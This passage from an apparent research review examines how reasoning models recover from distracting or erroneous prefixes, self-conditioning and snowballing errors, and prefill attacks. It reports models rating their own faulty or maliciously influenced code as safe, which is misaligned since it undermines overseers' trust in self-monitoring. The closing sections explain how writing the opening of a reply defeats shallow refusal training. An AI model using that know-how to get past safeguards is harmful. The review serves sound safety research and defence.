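AM-Thinking 32B has the best math score of all 15 models but recovers only a third of the time, while Qwen3 1.7B nearly always recovers despite scoring almost 23 points lower on the benchmarks. Among the ordinary Qwen3 models, recovery falls steadily with size. The exception is Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that recovers slightly more often than the 8B model. It uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it could be counted as either large or small.

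Li and Goyal describe these results in two ways that don't quite agree. They call recoverability "largely orthogonal" to benchmark performance, or mostly unrelated to it, but they also write that stronger models are often more fragile. Their scores fit the first description better. In math, the rank correlation between benchmark score and recovery is about −0.21, or almost exactly zero without LIMO and AM-Thinking. In code, where they tested 14 of the models, it is about −0.40. That may reflect a real negative trend, but there are too few models to distinguish either correlation from zero. The second description does fit Qwen3 and OpenThinker3, whose larger models recovered less often.

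The guidability test used problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts. Li and Goyal started the model's reasoning with 20% to 80% of a trace from a stronger model. No model then solved more than 9.2% of the math problems used for all ten models. On each model's own set of unsolved problems, the average solve rate was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the inserted passages already contained the right answer. Some models rejected a correct answer they had been given and moved on to a wrong one.

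These models could therefore be bound by a bad start without gaining much from a good one. An irrelevant passage only has to change the subject, and the model already has the ability to continue it. To benefit from a good passage, the model has to carry out the remaining steps, and these problems were chosen because it usually couldn't solve them. On problems the models could already solve, a stronger model's start did no harm, and they finished correctly at least 98% of the time.

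### The opening of the trace

A distracting passage at the start did the most damage in nearly every model, even though models seldom do any real work there and mostly restate the problem. Li and Goyal therefore kept the first paragraph and inserted the distraction after it. For the start position, this raised recovery from 21% to 74.5% for R1-Qwen 32B and from 32.5% to 75% for Qwen3 32B. Averaged over all five positions, every model except LIMO and AM-Thinking then recovered at least 79% of the time.

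So the restatement apparently has an effect that the question in the user's message doesn't have by itself. Perhaps the model checks later reasoning against the problem as stated in the trace. If an irrelevant passage comes first, the only problem stated there is the wrong one. This would explain why the 70B model in Yang and colleagues' experiment kept stopping to reconsider without noticing that it was answering the wrong question.

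However, the restatement doesn't explain everything. QwQ 32B gained nothing on average from keeping its first paragraph. Several models also recovered less often when the passage came 80% of the way through and the first paragraph was kept. Qwen3 30B-A3B fell from 95.5% to 66%. Li and Goyal don't explain this. Larger Qwen3 models also still recovered less often than smaller ones. With the first paragraph kept and the passage directly after it, the models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters recovered 100%, 95.5% and 75% of the time.

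Where the passage is inserted can even reverse the trend with model size. R1-Qwen 32B recovers less than half as often as the 1.5B model when the passage comes at the start, but at the 60% point it recovers 90.5% of the time and the 1.5B model only 67%. This largely reconciles the results of Yang and colleagues with those of von Recum and colleagues, who found that larger models recover better. Yang and colleagues always inserted the passage at the start, whereas von Recum and colleagues inserted it no earlier than about a tenth of the way through the trace, by which time a model has usually restated the problem. Von Recum and colleagues criticize the earlier design because they consider inserting the passage at the start closer to a prompt attack than to a disturbance of the model's own reasoning.

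Their models did not always recover easily from unrelated passages, though. The word "Wait" raised recovery by 20.5 points at the earliest position, so the average without it was at most about 80% on those logic problems. EXAONE Deep 32B, from one of the families that Yang and colleagues tested, had particular trouble with unrelated reasoning.

Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue a disturbed trace that another had begun. QwQ 32B recovered 97.1% of the time from traces by the 1.5B R1-Distill model and 99.3% of the time from its own. The 1.5B model recovered about 67% of the time from QwQ's traces and 65% from its own. When the disturbing passage came 30% of the way into the trace, recovery thus depended almost entirely on which model continued the trace.

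Irrelevant text alone does little harm. Aravindan and Kejriwal added irrelevant remarks, such as the birth year of a person in the problem, throughout correct partial solutions. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points across their 13 models, and by 6 points in the worst case, a 3-billion-parameter model. Those remarks appeared within work on the right problem, whereas the passages in the other two studies were the beginnings of work on a different one.

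Changing the length of the passage tests the earlier argument that a better predictor needs less text to work out what it is continuing. Li and Goyal repeated their experiment with distractions twice as long, using a separate set of problems for each model. With the passage at the start, recovery fell from 24.0% to 11.6% for R1-Qwen 1.5B and from 38.4% to 25.6% for the 7B model. For the 32B model, it was 8.4% with the shorter passage and 10.8% with the longer one. These results fit the argument, since the shorter passage was already enough to derail the largest model, while the smaller ones needed more text. Yang and colleagues' results show the same pattern. But in the three ordinary Qwen3 models, doubling the length changed recovery by only about one point or less, although the larger ones still recovered less often. In the mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, recovery fell from 36.8%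 to 31.6%. Lengths were also set as fractions of each model's own traces, so the number of tokens differed between models.

### Size or training recipe

Training can make a much larger difference than size. QwQ, AM-Thinking and LIMO all have 32 billion parameters and come from versions of the same Qwen2.5 model, yet QwQ recovers 79.7% of the time and the other two about 30%. Recovery rates among the 1.5B models range from 60.6% to 95.2%. The largest difference between two sizes within a family in the table is about 27 points, in Qwen3. Alibaba trained Qwen3 32B by reinforcement learning without distillation but distilled the smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones, so the training methods may explain some or all of the decline in this family.

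To find out which parts of training matter, Li and Goyal then distilled Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters from three teachers: AM-Thinking, QwQ and Qwen3 32B. The students of AM-Thinking had similar benchmark scores to the others but, like their teacher, recovered significantly less often. All the students had learned only from traces with correct answers, so whatever makes AM-Thinking easy to distract must be present even in its successful reasoning. Perhaps it rarely goes back to the question, but Li and Goyal did not identify the cause.

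Further training with reinforcement learning raised the recovery of AM-Thinking's students by 15 to 29 points, which closed the gap with the other students. The benchmark scores of AM-Thinking's students rose by only 5 to 8 points. Li and Goyal suggest that imitation trains a model only on successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning also exposes it to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from them.

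Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, found an effect in the same direction with four base models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model part of a correct solution to a competition problem, followed by a step from a different problem. For the three smaller models, the share of runs that still ended correctly was 4 to 7 percentage points higher after reinforcement learning than after distillation alone. For the 32B model it was 29 points higher, but this figure is harder to interpret because they compared their own distilled version with another team's reinforcement-learning version. These are shares of all runs, including those on problems the models couldn't solve anyway. Gemma 3 12B, for example, went from 9.0% to 13.2%, which corresponds to keeping about half of its normal successes after reinforcement learning, compared with 38% after distillation alone.

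They also trained models to find their way through mazes, then wrote a path into a dead end for the models to continue. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3 8B assigned an average probability of 15.4% to the move back out, compared with 0.7% before. The training also led the models to produce fewer distinct lines of reasoning from the same starting point. Their stronger preferences about how to continue did not make them more likely to stay on a bad path.

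But reinforcement learning doesn't always help. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, trained the 1.5B R1-Distill model in several ways and then started its reasoning with the first 30% of one of its own wrong or correct solutions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no inserted start.

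| Training | Average on math benchmarks (%) | Fall after a wrong start | Rise after a correct start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 40.6 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| Ordinary, on problems it almost always solves | 40.7 | 13.1 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary, on medium-difficulty problems | 44.0 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| From wrong starts, length set by difficulty | 44.5 | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| From wrong starts, always cut halfway | 44.3 | 3.3 | 12.3 |

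Ordinary training on medium-difficulty problems made the model better at math but more easily misled by a wrong start. Training that began from wrong starts improved its math just as much and made it much harder to mislead. All five versions have the same number of parameters, and the last three have nearly the same benchmark score, so this comparison is the clearest evidence that neither size nor math ability determines how well a model recovers. However, the models trained on wrong starts also gained less from correct ones, as if they had come to rely less on any inserted reasoning. Kim and colleagues tested only this small model.

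These results seem to conflict with Li and Goyal's. Kim and colleagues started from R1-Qwen 1.5B, which Li and Goyal also tested. Li and Goyal tested two versions of it that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning, and these recovered from unrelated passages 82% and 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the original. One of the two was trained on problems from DeepScaleR, the collection from which Kim and colleagues drew their medium-difficulty problems. The conflict may therefore come from the kind of passage each study used. Ordinary reinforcement learning may teach a model to notice when it has strayed from the problem, but not when it has made a mistake in solving it. The amount of training also differed, so this remains a guess.

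*Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) supports the narrower point that models need training on bad starts to recover from them. Reinforcement learning on deliberately flawed traces made a model about 5 points more robust to misleading prefills without lowering its normal accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not produce the same improvement.

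Size may still have an effect of its own when the passage comes first. Larger models did no better in the s1.1 family, where the training recipe changed little with size. R1-Qwen 32B also did worse than the two smaller R1-Qwen models, which DeepSeek had distilled from the same teacher. Any such effect is narrow, because recovery improved with size in these three models when the passage came later.

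### Larger models

Stronger models mostly seem to recover better, but the evidence comes from easier or different tests. The larger models in Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment recovered well from false equations, but those were in a partial solution that the models had to complete. In *V-REX* (2025), a benchmark in which models answer a chain of questions about an image, large proprietary models recovered much better than small open ones from a badly chosen plan, but no better from wrong answers to the intermediate questions.

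*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) studied failures that arose in the models' own reasoning rather than inserted ones. On tasks that require step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary chat models. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark that depends more on recognizing patterns, the chat models recovered more often and scored higher overall, 58.4% against 54.1%.

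None of these studies takes a model with more than 70 billion parameters and repeats the test that produced the inverse trend, in which a short irrelevant passage is placed at the very start of the reasoning. Yang and colleagues could not run it on OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because outsiders have no access to those models' reasoning. But the experiments on questions of taste described earlier used thought injection on two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Researchers could insert irrelevant passages into these models' reasoning, at the start and again after the restatement of the problem, to see whether the largest models are still easier to distract only when the passage comes first.

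## A model's consistency with its own earlier mistakes and choices

In the recovery experiments, the distracting passage came from a different problem or a different model. In a long task, most of the prefix is the model's own text, including its mistakes. Two causes could keep a model consistent with that text. The first is pattern continuation, in which errors in earlier turns make another error more likely, as in the argument about inferring a careless author. The second is commitment, in which the model stands by an answer because the answer is its own, much as people tend to defend their decisions.

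Pattern continuation should produce new mistakes on new inputs, while commitment should make a model keep an old answer, defend it or judge it too leniently. An experimenter can also separate the two by showing the model the same text twice, presented once as its own and once as someone else's. If the effect disappears when the text is presented as someone else's, commitment is the more likely cause.

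This test alone isn't conclusive, because a model can also continue a pattern it associates with a particular speaker. Liu and colleagues found that reckless advice affected Gemini's later answers mainly when the prompt presented it as the assistant's earlier replies. A model that has learned that one speaker's turns resemble each other will treat its own turns differently from a user's, even if it has no tendency to defend them. So it also matters whether the model makes new errors or keeps an old answer.

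### A running total with mistakes in its history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests models on a task that is easy at every step. A dictionary in the prompt assigns each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the total. The researchers tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all without reasoning. All but the two 4B models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

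The researchers marked a turn correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the task went on, so mistakes became more likely at later turns. The cause could be the growing length of the prefix or the errors in it. To find out, they replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any decline since the first turn comes from length. Any further decline as the share of wrong totals rises is self-conditioning.

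Both length and self-conditioning reduced accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy with length, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But all three became less accurate as the researchers added wrong totals to the history. Scale therefore largely removes the effect of length over 100 turns, but it does not remove self-conditioning.

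Whether scale makes self-conditioning worse is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, larger size does not reduce the effect, while according to the caption of the main results figure, larger size increases it. The abstract's weaker claim is safer, because Sinha and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't calculate how much each model loses, and the answer can depend on the method of calculation. In an invented example, a history full of errors lowers a small model's accuracy from 50% to 20% and a large model's from 98% to 50%. The large model loses more percentage points (48 versus 30) but a smaller share of its accuracy (about half versus three fifths), so the effect grows with size by the first measure and shrinks by the second.

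The experiment also leaves open whether the wrong totals have to be the model's own. Nobody has repeated it with the same totals attributed to someone else, such as a colleague whose work the model takes over at turn 100. But the new errors look more like continuing a pattern than standing by earlier answers, since adding the next number wrongly doesn't make the model more consistent with its old totals.

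### Why reasoning removes the effect

The Qwen3 models did not self-condition with reasoning switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models more focused on completing the task and less inclined to produce the most probable continuation. It may also help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each new turn more independently. In the reasoning traces they inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. A model that ignores its last total presumably has to add up all the numbers again, so an error in that total wouldn't carry over.

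The paper's other tests don't show whether self-conditioning is prevented by reasoning training or by deleting earlier reasoning from the prefix. Gemma 3 models, which lack this training, still self-conditioned when asked to think step by step. However, their earlier reasoning had to stay in the prefix because they stopped reasoning without it, so they differed from the reasoning models in both training and deletion. A reasoning model whose earlier traces stay in the prefix would be a better comparison.

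Deleting old turns does help models without reasoning. Keeping only the most recent turns let Gemma 3 12B perform well for longer, and keeping fewer turns helped more. This works only because the running total contains everything the model needs from the past. Asking models to check their previous total at every turn worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models early on, but the checks soon filled the available context. Qwen3 models with reasoning hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

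Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' records of failed runs by AI agents. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. In these runs, the agent repeated an earlier mistake until it could no longer succeed. But the estimates come from reading the records, and an agent that doesn't know how to do a task will also repeat its mistakes. Showing that the earlier errors caused the later ones requires changing the history, as in the running-total experiment.

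### A corrupted count

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, used an even simpler quantity, a running count. Qwen3 8B, with reasoning off, processed 400 records one at a time and had to begin each reply with the number of records so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's own replies, at around step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a line with the correct count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

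Going from a false 111 to 112 resembles the box task, in which models carried a falsified line forward. It is not self-conditioning, because the arithmetic is correct. The model's replies from before the change still showed correct counts, but the task asked it to carry the previous count forward.

Giving the model the correct count once worked less well than giving it before every message. Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, which led to counting errors in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. When the correct count was also stated before each message, no run had an error. When neutral text of the same length replaced the count, 19 runs had errors. In another condition, the model was given the correct count only once, right after its first error. Of the 15 runs with an error, 4 then stayed correct to the end, 4 recovered but later failed again, 6 recovered only briefly or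 never, and 1 ended too soon to judge. In the runs that never recovered, the model's next count continued from its own wrong number.

The model also had to flag records it had already seen, and it became worse at this after step 200 even in runs with no previous error of any kind. On one of Serval's two machines, the rate rose from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These counts are small, but they suggest that not all decline in long tasks comes from self-conditioning. Larger Qwen3 models recognized repeated records much more reliably. Serval ran the corrupted-count test only on the 8B model, so that test cannot show a trend with model size.

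### Hallucinations that snowball

Zhang, Press and colleagues described a similar effect within single answers in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), two years before the running-total experiment. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities, with 500 questions of each kind. These questions are hard to answer without working through intermediate steps, but both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then gave reasons. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

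When asked separately about the false reasons they had given, ChatGPT recognized 67% as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Zhang and colleagues call such claims snowballed hallucinations, because the model apparently had the knowledge to avoid them and made them only after a wrong first word. GPT-4 answered fewer of the original questions correctly, 17% compared with 40% for ChatGPT.

These numbers don't establish that the stronger model snowballs more. The right answer was the same for every question in a set, so a slight preference for "Yes" or "No" could produce a large difference in accuracy. The follow-up questions have a similar weakness, because when a model invents a factor, the correct reply to "Is it divisible by 13?" is always "No", and a model that tends to answer "No" will seem to recognize its mistakes. The new conversation also removed the whole earlier answer, so the comparison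 doesn't show whether it mattered that the answer was the model's own.

Asking the models to think step by step reduced wrong answers to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. But it did not help GPT-4 recover once it had made a mistake. About 95% of its remaining wrong answers still contained a snowballed claim, now because of a mistake earlier in the reasoning.

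*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured snowballing against model size in long factual answers, using a Claude model with web search to check each claim. For Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, a claim was unsupported 74% of the time after a supported claim and about 80% of the time after an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.08. For Qwen3 8B, the rates were 29% and about 50%, a ratio of 1.71. The 8B model made fewer unsupported claims in both situations, but its rate was about 21 percentage points higher after an unsupported claim, compared with about 6 points for the smallest model.

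Chakrabarti's broader finding, that larger models deteriorate more from the start of an answer to its end, also depends heavily on the measure. Chakrabarti expresses the deterioration as a percentage of the starting rate, and the last column of the table converts this into percentage points.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported claims at the start (%) | Relative rise by the end (%) | Approximate rise in points |
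|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0 | 13.9 | 9 |
| 1.7B | 38.3 | 48.5 | 19 |
| 4B | 26.5 | 86.6 | 23 |
| 8B | 21.2 | 96.6 | 20 |
| 14B | 18.7 | 82.1 | 15 |
| 32B | 11.1 | 152.8 | 17 |

From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the rise in error rate, measured in percentage points, doesn't grow with model size. The relative rise grows mainly because larger models start with fewer errors. By the end of an answer, the 32B model's error rate is about 28%, still far below the smallest model's starting rate. The paper's opening claim that bigger models are less reliable doesn't follow from this table.

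The ratio between neighboring claims is better evidence, since it also grows in percentage points, but it is a correlation. Neighboring claims often concern the same part of a subject. A model that knows a politician's career well but their childhood badly will make several errors in a row about the childhood, even if none of them causes the next. Chakrabarti tried to control for difficulty by using only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, but that doesn't remove differences in difficulty within an answer.

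Chakrabarti also intervened while a smaller model was writing, using a stronger model to score the candidate tokens. The software made the smaller model less likely to choose tokens on which the two models' disagreement was far from its average. Doing this only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of second unsupported claims. What a model writes after a fabrication evidently affects whether it makes another unsupported claim. However, the method relies on a stronger model's judgment and leaves the first fabrication in place. A more direct test would replace the fabricated claim with a true one and let the model continue, as Sinha and colleagues did with totals.

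### Standing by a choice

In psychology experiments, people who write an essay against their own view often move towards the position they argued, especially if they believe they chose to write it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or one on an unrelated topic. It then rated him on four questions, with instructions to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. Across 900 runs, its ratings still moved strongly towards the essay's position.

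Half of the prompts required GPT-4o to write a positive essay or a negative one. The rest offered it a free choice but stated that one kind would be more useful. The gap between the ratings after positive and negative essays was 3.2 standard deviations without a choice and 4.2 with one. Lehr and colleagues accept that the prefix may explain part of the shift, because a positive essay makes further positive text more likely. They argue that this can't explain the extra shift under choice, which remained after they controlled for the quality of the essays.

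Most of the effect was present without any choice, so the experiment supports pattern continuation more than commitment. The extra shift when the model had a choice could also come from the model imitating how people behave after a free choice, a well-known finding in psychology. The effect size is also easy to misread, because the standard deviation describes repeated runs of one model, which probably vary less than different people do. Lehr and colleagues tested no other model and never presented the essay as someone else's.

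In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is less likely to change its answer when it can see it. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a fictional language model with a stated accuracy. Before the final choice, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice supported the opposite option, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%.

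Seeing its own earlier answer raised the model's confidence in that option by about 21 percentage points, even though the model had just produced the answer from the same question and so gained no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another language model of similar size. In that case, the model changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. One would expect the reverse from a rational judge, since only another model's opinion would add evidence.

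Simple copying doesn't explain the result. In an easy task about even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's correct first answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer. It could still reject an answer attributed to it when the error was obvious. The model also didn't resist advice in general. When its own answer was hidden, it responded to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' rule would justify, and to supporting advice almost exactly as the rule requires.

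Kumaran and colleagues found the same preference for a visible first answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview. They gave those models harder questions to keep accuracy at about 75%, and did not measure whether the preference changed with model size.

### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, applied the comparison between own and other text to mistakes. The same wrong solution appears either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The *self-correction blind spot* is

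1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The measure is 0% if the error's position makes no difference and 100% if the model never corrects the error in its own reply. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models and three sets of problems. On school arithmetic problems, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 18% when it was in their own reply. This supports the earlier suggestion that models correct a "partial solution" more readily because it comes from someone else.

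The table shows results for the hardest problems, which contain real errors from language models' solutions. The last column gives accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Model | Error in user's message (%) | Error in model's reply (%) | Blind spot | Reply followed by "Wait" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.1 | 2.0 | 0.89 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.9 | 24.6 | 0.32 | 46.0 |
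| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6 | 14.1 | 0.76 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.2 | 15.4 | 0.75 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 70.5 | 25.4 | 0.64 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4 | 8.3 | 0.89 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 78.6 | 34.8 | 0.56 | 70.5 |

There is no consistent trend with size. The larger Llama model had a much smaller blind spot than the smaller one, the two Qwen2.5 models were almost equal, and Qwen3 32B did worse than both the smaller and the larger Qwen3 models. On the school problems, Qwen2.5 72B corrected errors in its own reply far more often than the 7B model (58% versus 19%), but all three Qwen3 models stayed below 10%.

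Training makes a clearer difference. Reasoning models had blind spots near zero or below it. Typical training datasets for chat models contain almost no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", whereas a typical reasoning trace in two of the datasets used for reasoning models contains 30 to 170 of them. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on only 5,306 examples that included such corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding "Wait" without any training reduced the average blind spot by 89%.

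These results suggest that models without reasoning lack a habit of correcting themselves, not that they defend their errors. The design also makes correction harder when the error is in the model's own reply. The model has to respond to an error in the user's message, but it can simply stop after a complete wrong answer of its own, and "Wait" prevents it from stopping. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate who made the error from where it appears, and so attributes the effect to conversational role rather than authorship.

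An experiment on the models' activations supports that description. Tsui calculated the average difference in activations between the two positions and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own reply. On the school problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 2% to as much as 31%, compared with 65% when the error was in the user's message. "Wait" hardly changed the activations along this direction, so it apparently works differently.

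The 64.5% average is for inserted errors and overstates the problem for errors that models make themselves. When Tsui took uncorrected errors from the output of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and moved them into the user's message, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

### Judging one's own actions

Developers sometimes ask an AI agent to check its own work, for instance to decide whether code it wrote is safe to use. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on such judgments in *Self-Attribution Bias*. A model rated the same action either in a fresh conversation, where the user's message contained the action, or in a follow-up to an assistant turn that contained it.

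The models rated actions as safer and more correct when they appeared in the assistant's turn, and the ratings of bad actions rose the most. In a fresh conversation, the models rated working code above faulty code in 99% of comparisons. The figure fell to 92% when the code was in the previous assistant turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in a single reply. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve code in which they had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the same models could identify the faults in a fresh conversation.

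Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect if the code was in the user's message. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that naming another author removed the bias. Perhaps a statement about authorship can remove the bias when the model would otherwise treat an answer as its own, but can't create it. But the tasks were very different, and nobody has tested both kinds of statement on the same task.

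The bias was strongest when a model rated something it had just generated, and much weaker or absent when the researchers put another author's work in the assistant's turn. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognize their own output in some way, an ability that a later section examines. Because of this difference, a developer who tests a model's judgment on a fixed set of other models' actions will overestimate how well it monitors itself.

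Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias, whereas self-conditioning and the blind spot both nearly disappeared with reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that o1-preview, a reasoning model, favored its first answer when that answer was visible. Favoring one's own choices therefore seems separate from repeating one's own errors, and training on long reasoning may not remove this preference. How the preference changes with capability is unknown. Khullar and colleagues tested GPT-5 in three sizes and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models in two, but designed their comparisons to measure the effect of presentation, not size.

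## Attacks that write the opening of the model's answer

Models without reasoning seldom correct an error in their own reply, even when they would correct the same error in a user's message. A prefill attack exploits a similar weakness: the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply so that the model seems to have already agreed to a harmful request. Only the refusal learned in post-training counteracts this opening, so whether the attack succeeds depends heavily on which part of a reply that training affects.

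### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They gave chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

They then started the replies of base models, which have had no safety training, with refusals like these. Without a prefill, the Llama base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and the Gemma base model 85.4%. When the reply started with one of these refusals, the rates fell to between 2% and 16% for Llama and between 1% and 14% for Gemma, depending on the wording. People who decline a request seldom go on to fulfil it, so a model learns in pretraining how to continue a refusal. Safety training then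 only has to make the model likely to start with one.

To test whether training had produced this shortcut, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the same instructions. At each position in these answers, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chat model's and the base model's next-token distributions. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a reply contains a little harmful text, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

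The probability of a harmful reply h₁ … hₙ to a request x shows why this matters:

P(h₁ … hₙ | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Suppose the first factor is 0.5 and the second is 0.9. Training that lowers the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged reduces the product from 0.45 to 0.0009, so the model looks safe in ordinary use. An attacker who writes h₁ removes the first factor, and the rest of the answer still has probability 0.9.

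Ordinary training does little to change the second factor. People who write example replies don't start to answer a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalized. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the success of prefill attacks to incomplete learning at later token positions.

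The table shows how often Llama 2 7B chat gave a harmful response, as judged by GPT-4, when its reply began with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The second row shows results for the same model after the additional training described below.

| Attack success rate (%) | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
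| After training on recoveries | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

These figures allow a rough version of the test proposed earlier, which plots the log odds of a harmful answer against the length of the opening. Without a prefill, the original model gave harmful answers at most 1.5% of the time. The log odds rise by about 3.9 nats over the first 5 tokens and by only 0.6 over the next 35. If every token added the same evidence about the author, the next 35 would add seven times as much as the first 5. So the opening seems to work mainly by carrying the reply past the point where the model would refuse. The contrast is too large to ignore, though averaging over requests of varying difficulty flattens the curve and so probably exaggerates it.

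This mechanism gives no reason to expect vulnerability to rise or fall with capability. A larger model with equally shallow safety training would be about as vulnerable as a smaller one, and a developer could protect either by extending the training further into the reply.

### Training models to recover

Qi and colleagues trained a model to switch to a refusal after starting a harmful answer. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time an example was drawn for training, the refusal came directly after the instruction. The other half, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original replies, to keep its behavior on other requests from changing.

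Attack success fell to under 5% at all four lengths. The model lost little in general quality, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8% before the training. Two attacks that don't use a prefill also became less successful. Success fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for prompts with an optimized string of characters at the end, and from 54.9% to 11.3% for repeated sampling with unusual settings. Both attacks depend on getting the model to start with something other than a refusal. The training was much less effective against an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples.

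Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested whether this kind of training still works when the harmful opening is much longer. They fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length and used its answers as prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. With 25 tokens, ordinary chat models' refusal rates on one set of requests fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for recent models such as gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

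Recovery training helped less as the openings got longer, with refusal rates down to around 40% at 500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it merely moves the point of failure deeper into the reply. That seems slightly harsh, because at 500 tokens a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time on four sets of requests, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% of the time. If its training resembled Qi and colleagues' original recipe, which stopped at 100 tokens, what the model learned carried over to much longer openings, though not reliably.

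The two papers also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases, so a model that changed the subject without such a phrase, or refused later, counted as failing to refuse. A refusal rate of 40% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the attacks produced a useful harmful answer.

Newer training methods suppress unsafe text further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures this suppression token by token. Between positions 20 and 100, it averaged 3.3 across three models after a standard method that trains on preferred and rejected replies, and 9.0 after a staged version of that method. The staged version also made the models more robust to prefills. The measurements stop at position 128, so they can't show whether the models would withstand the longer openings that defeated earlier remedies.

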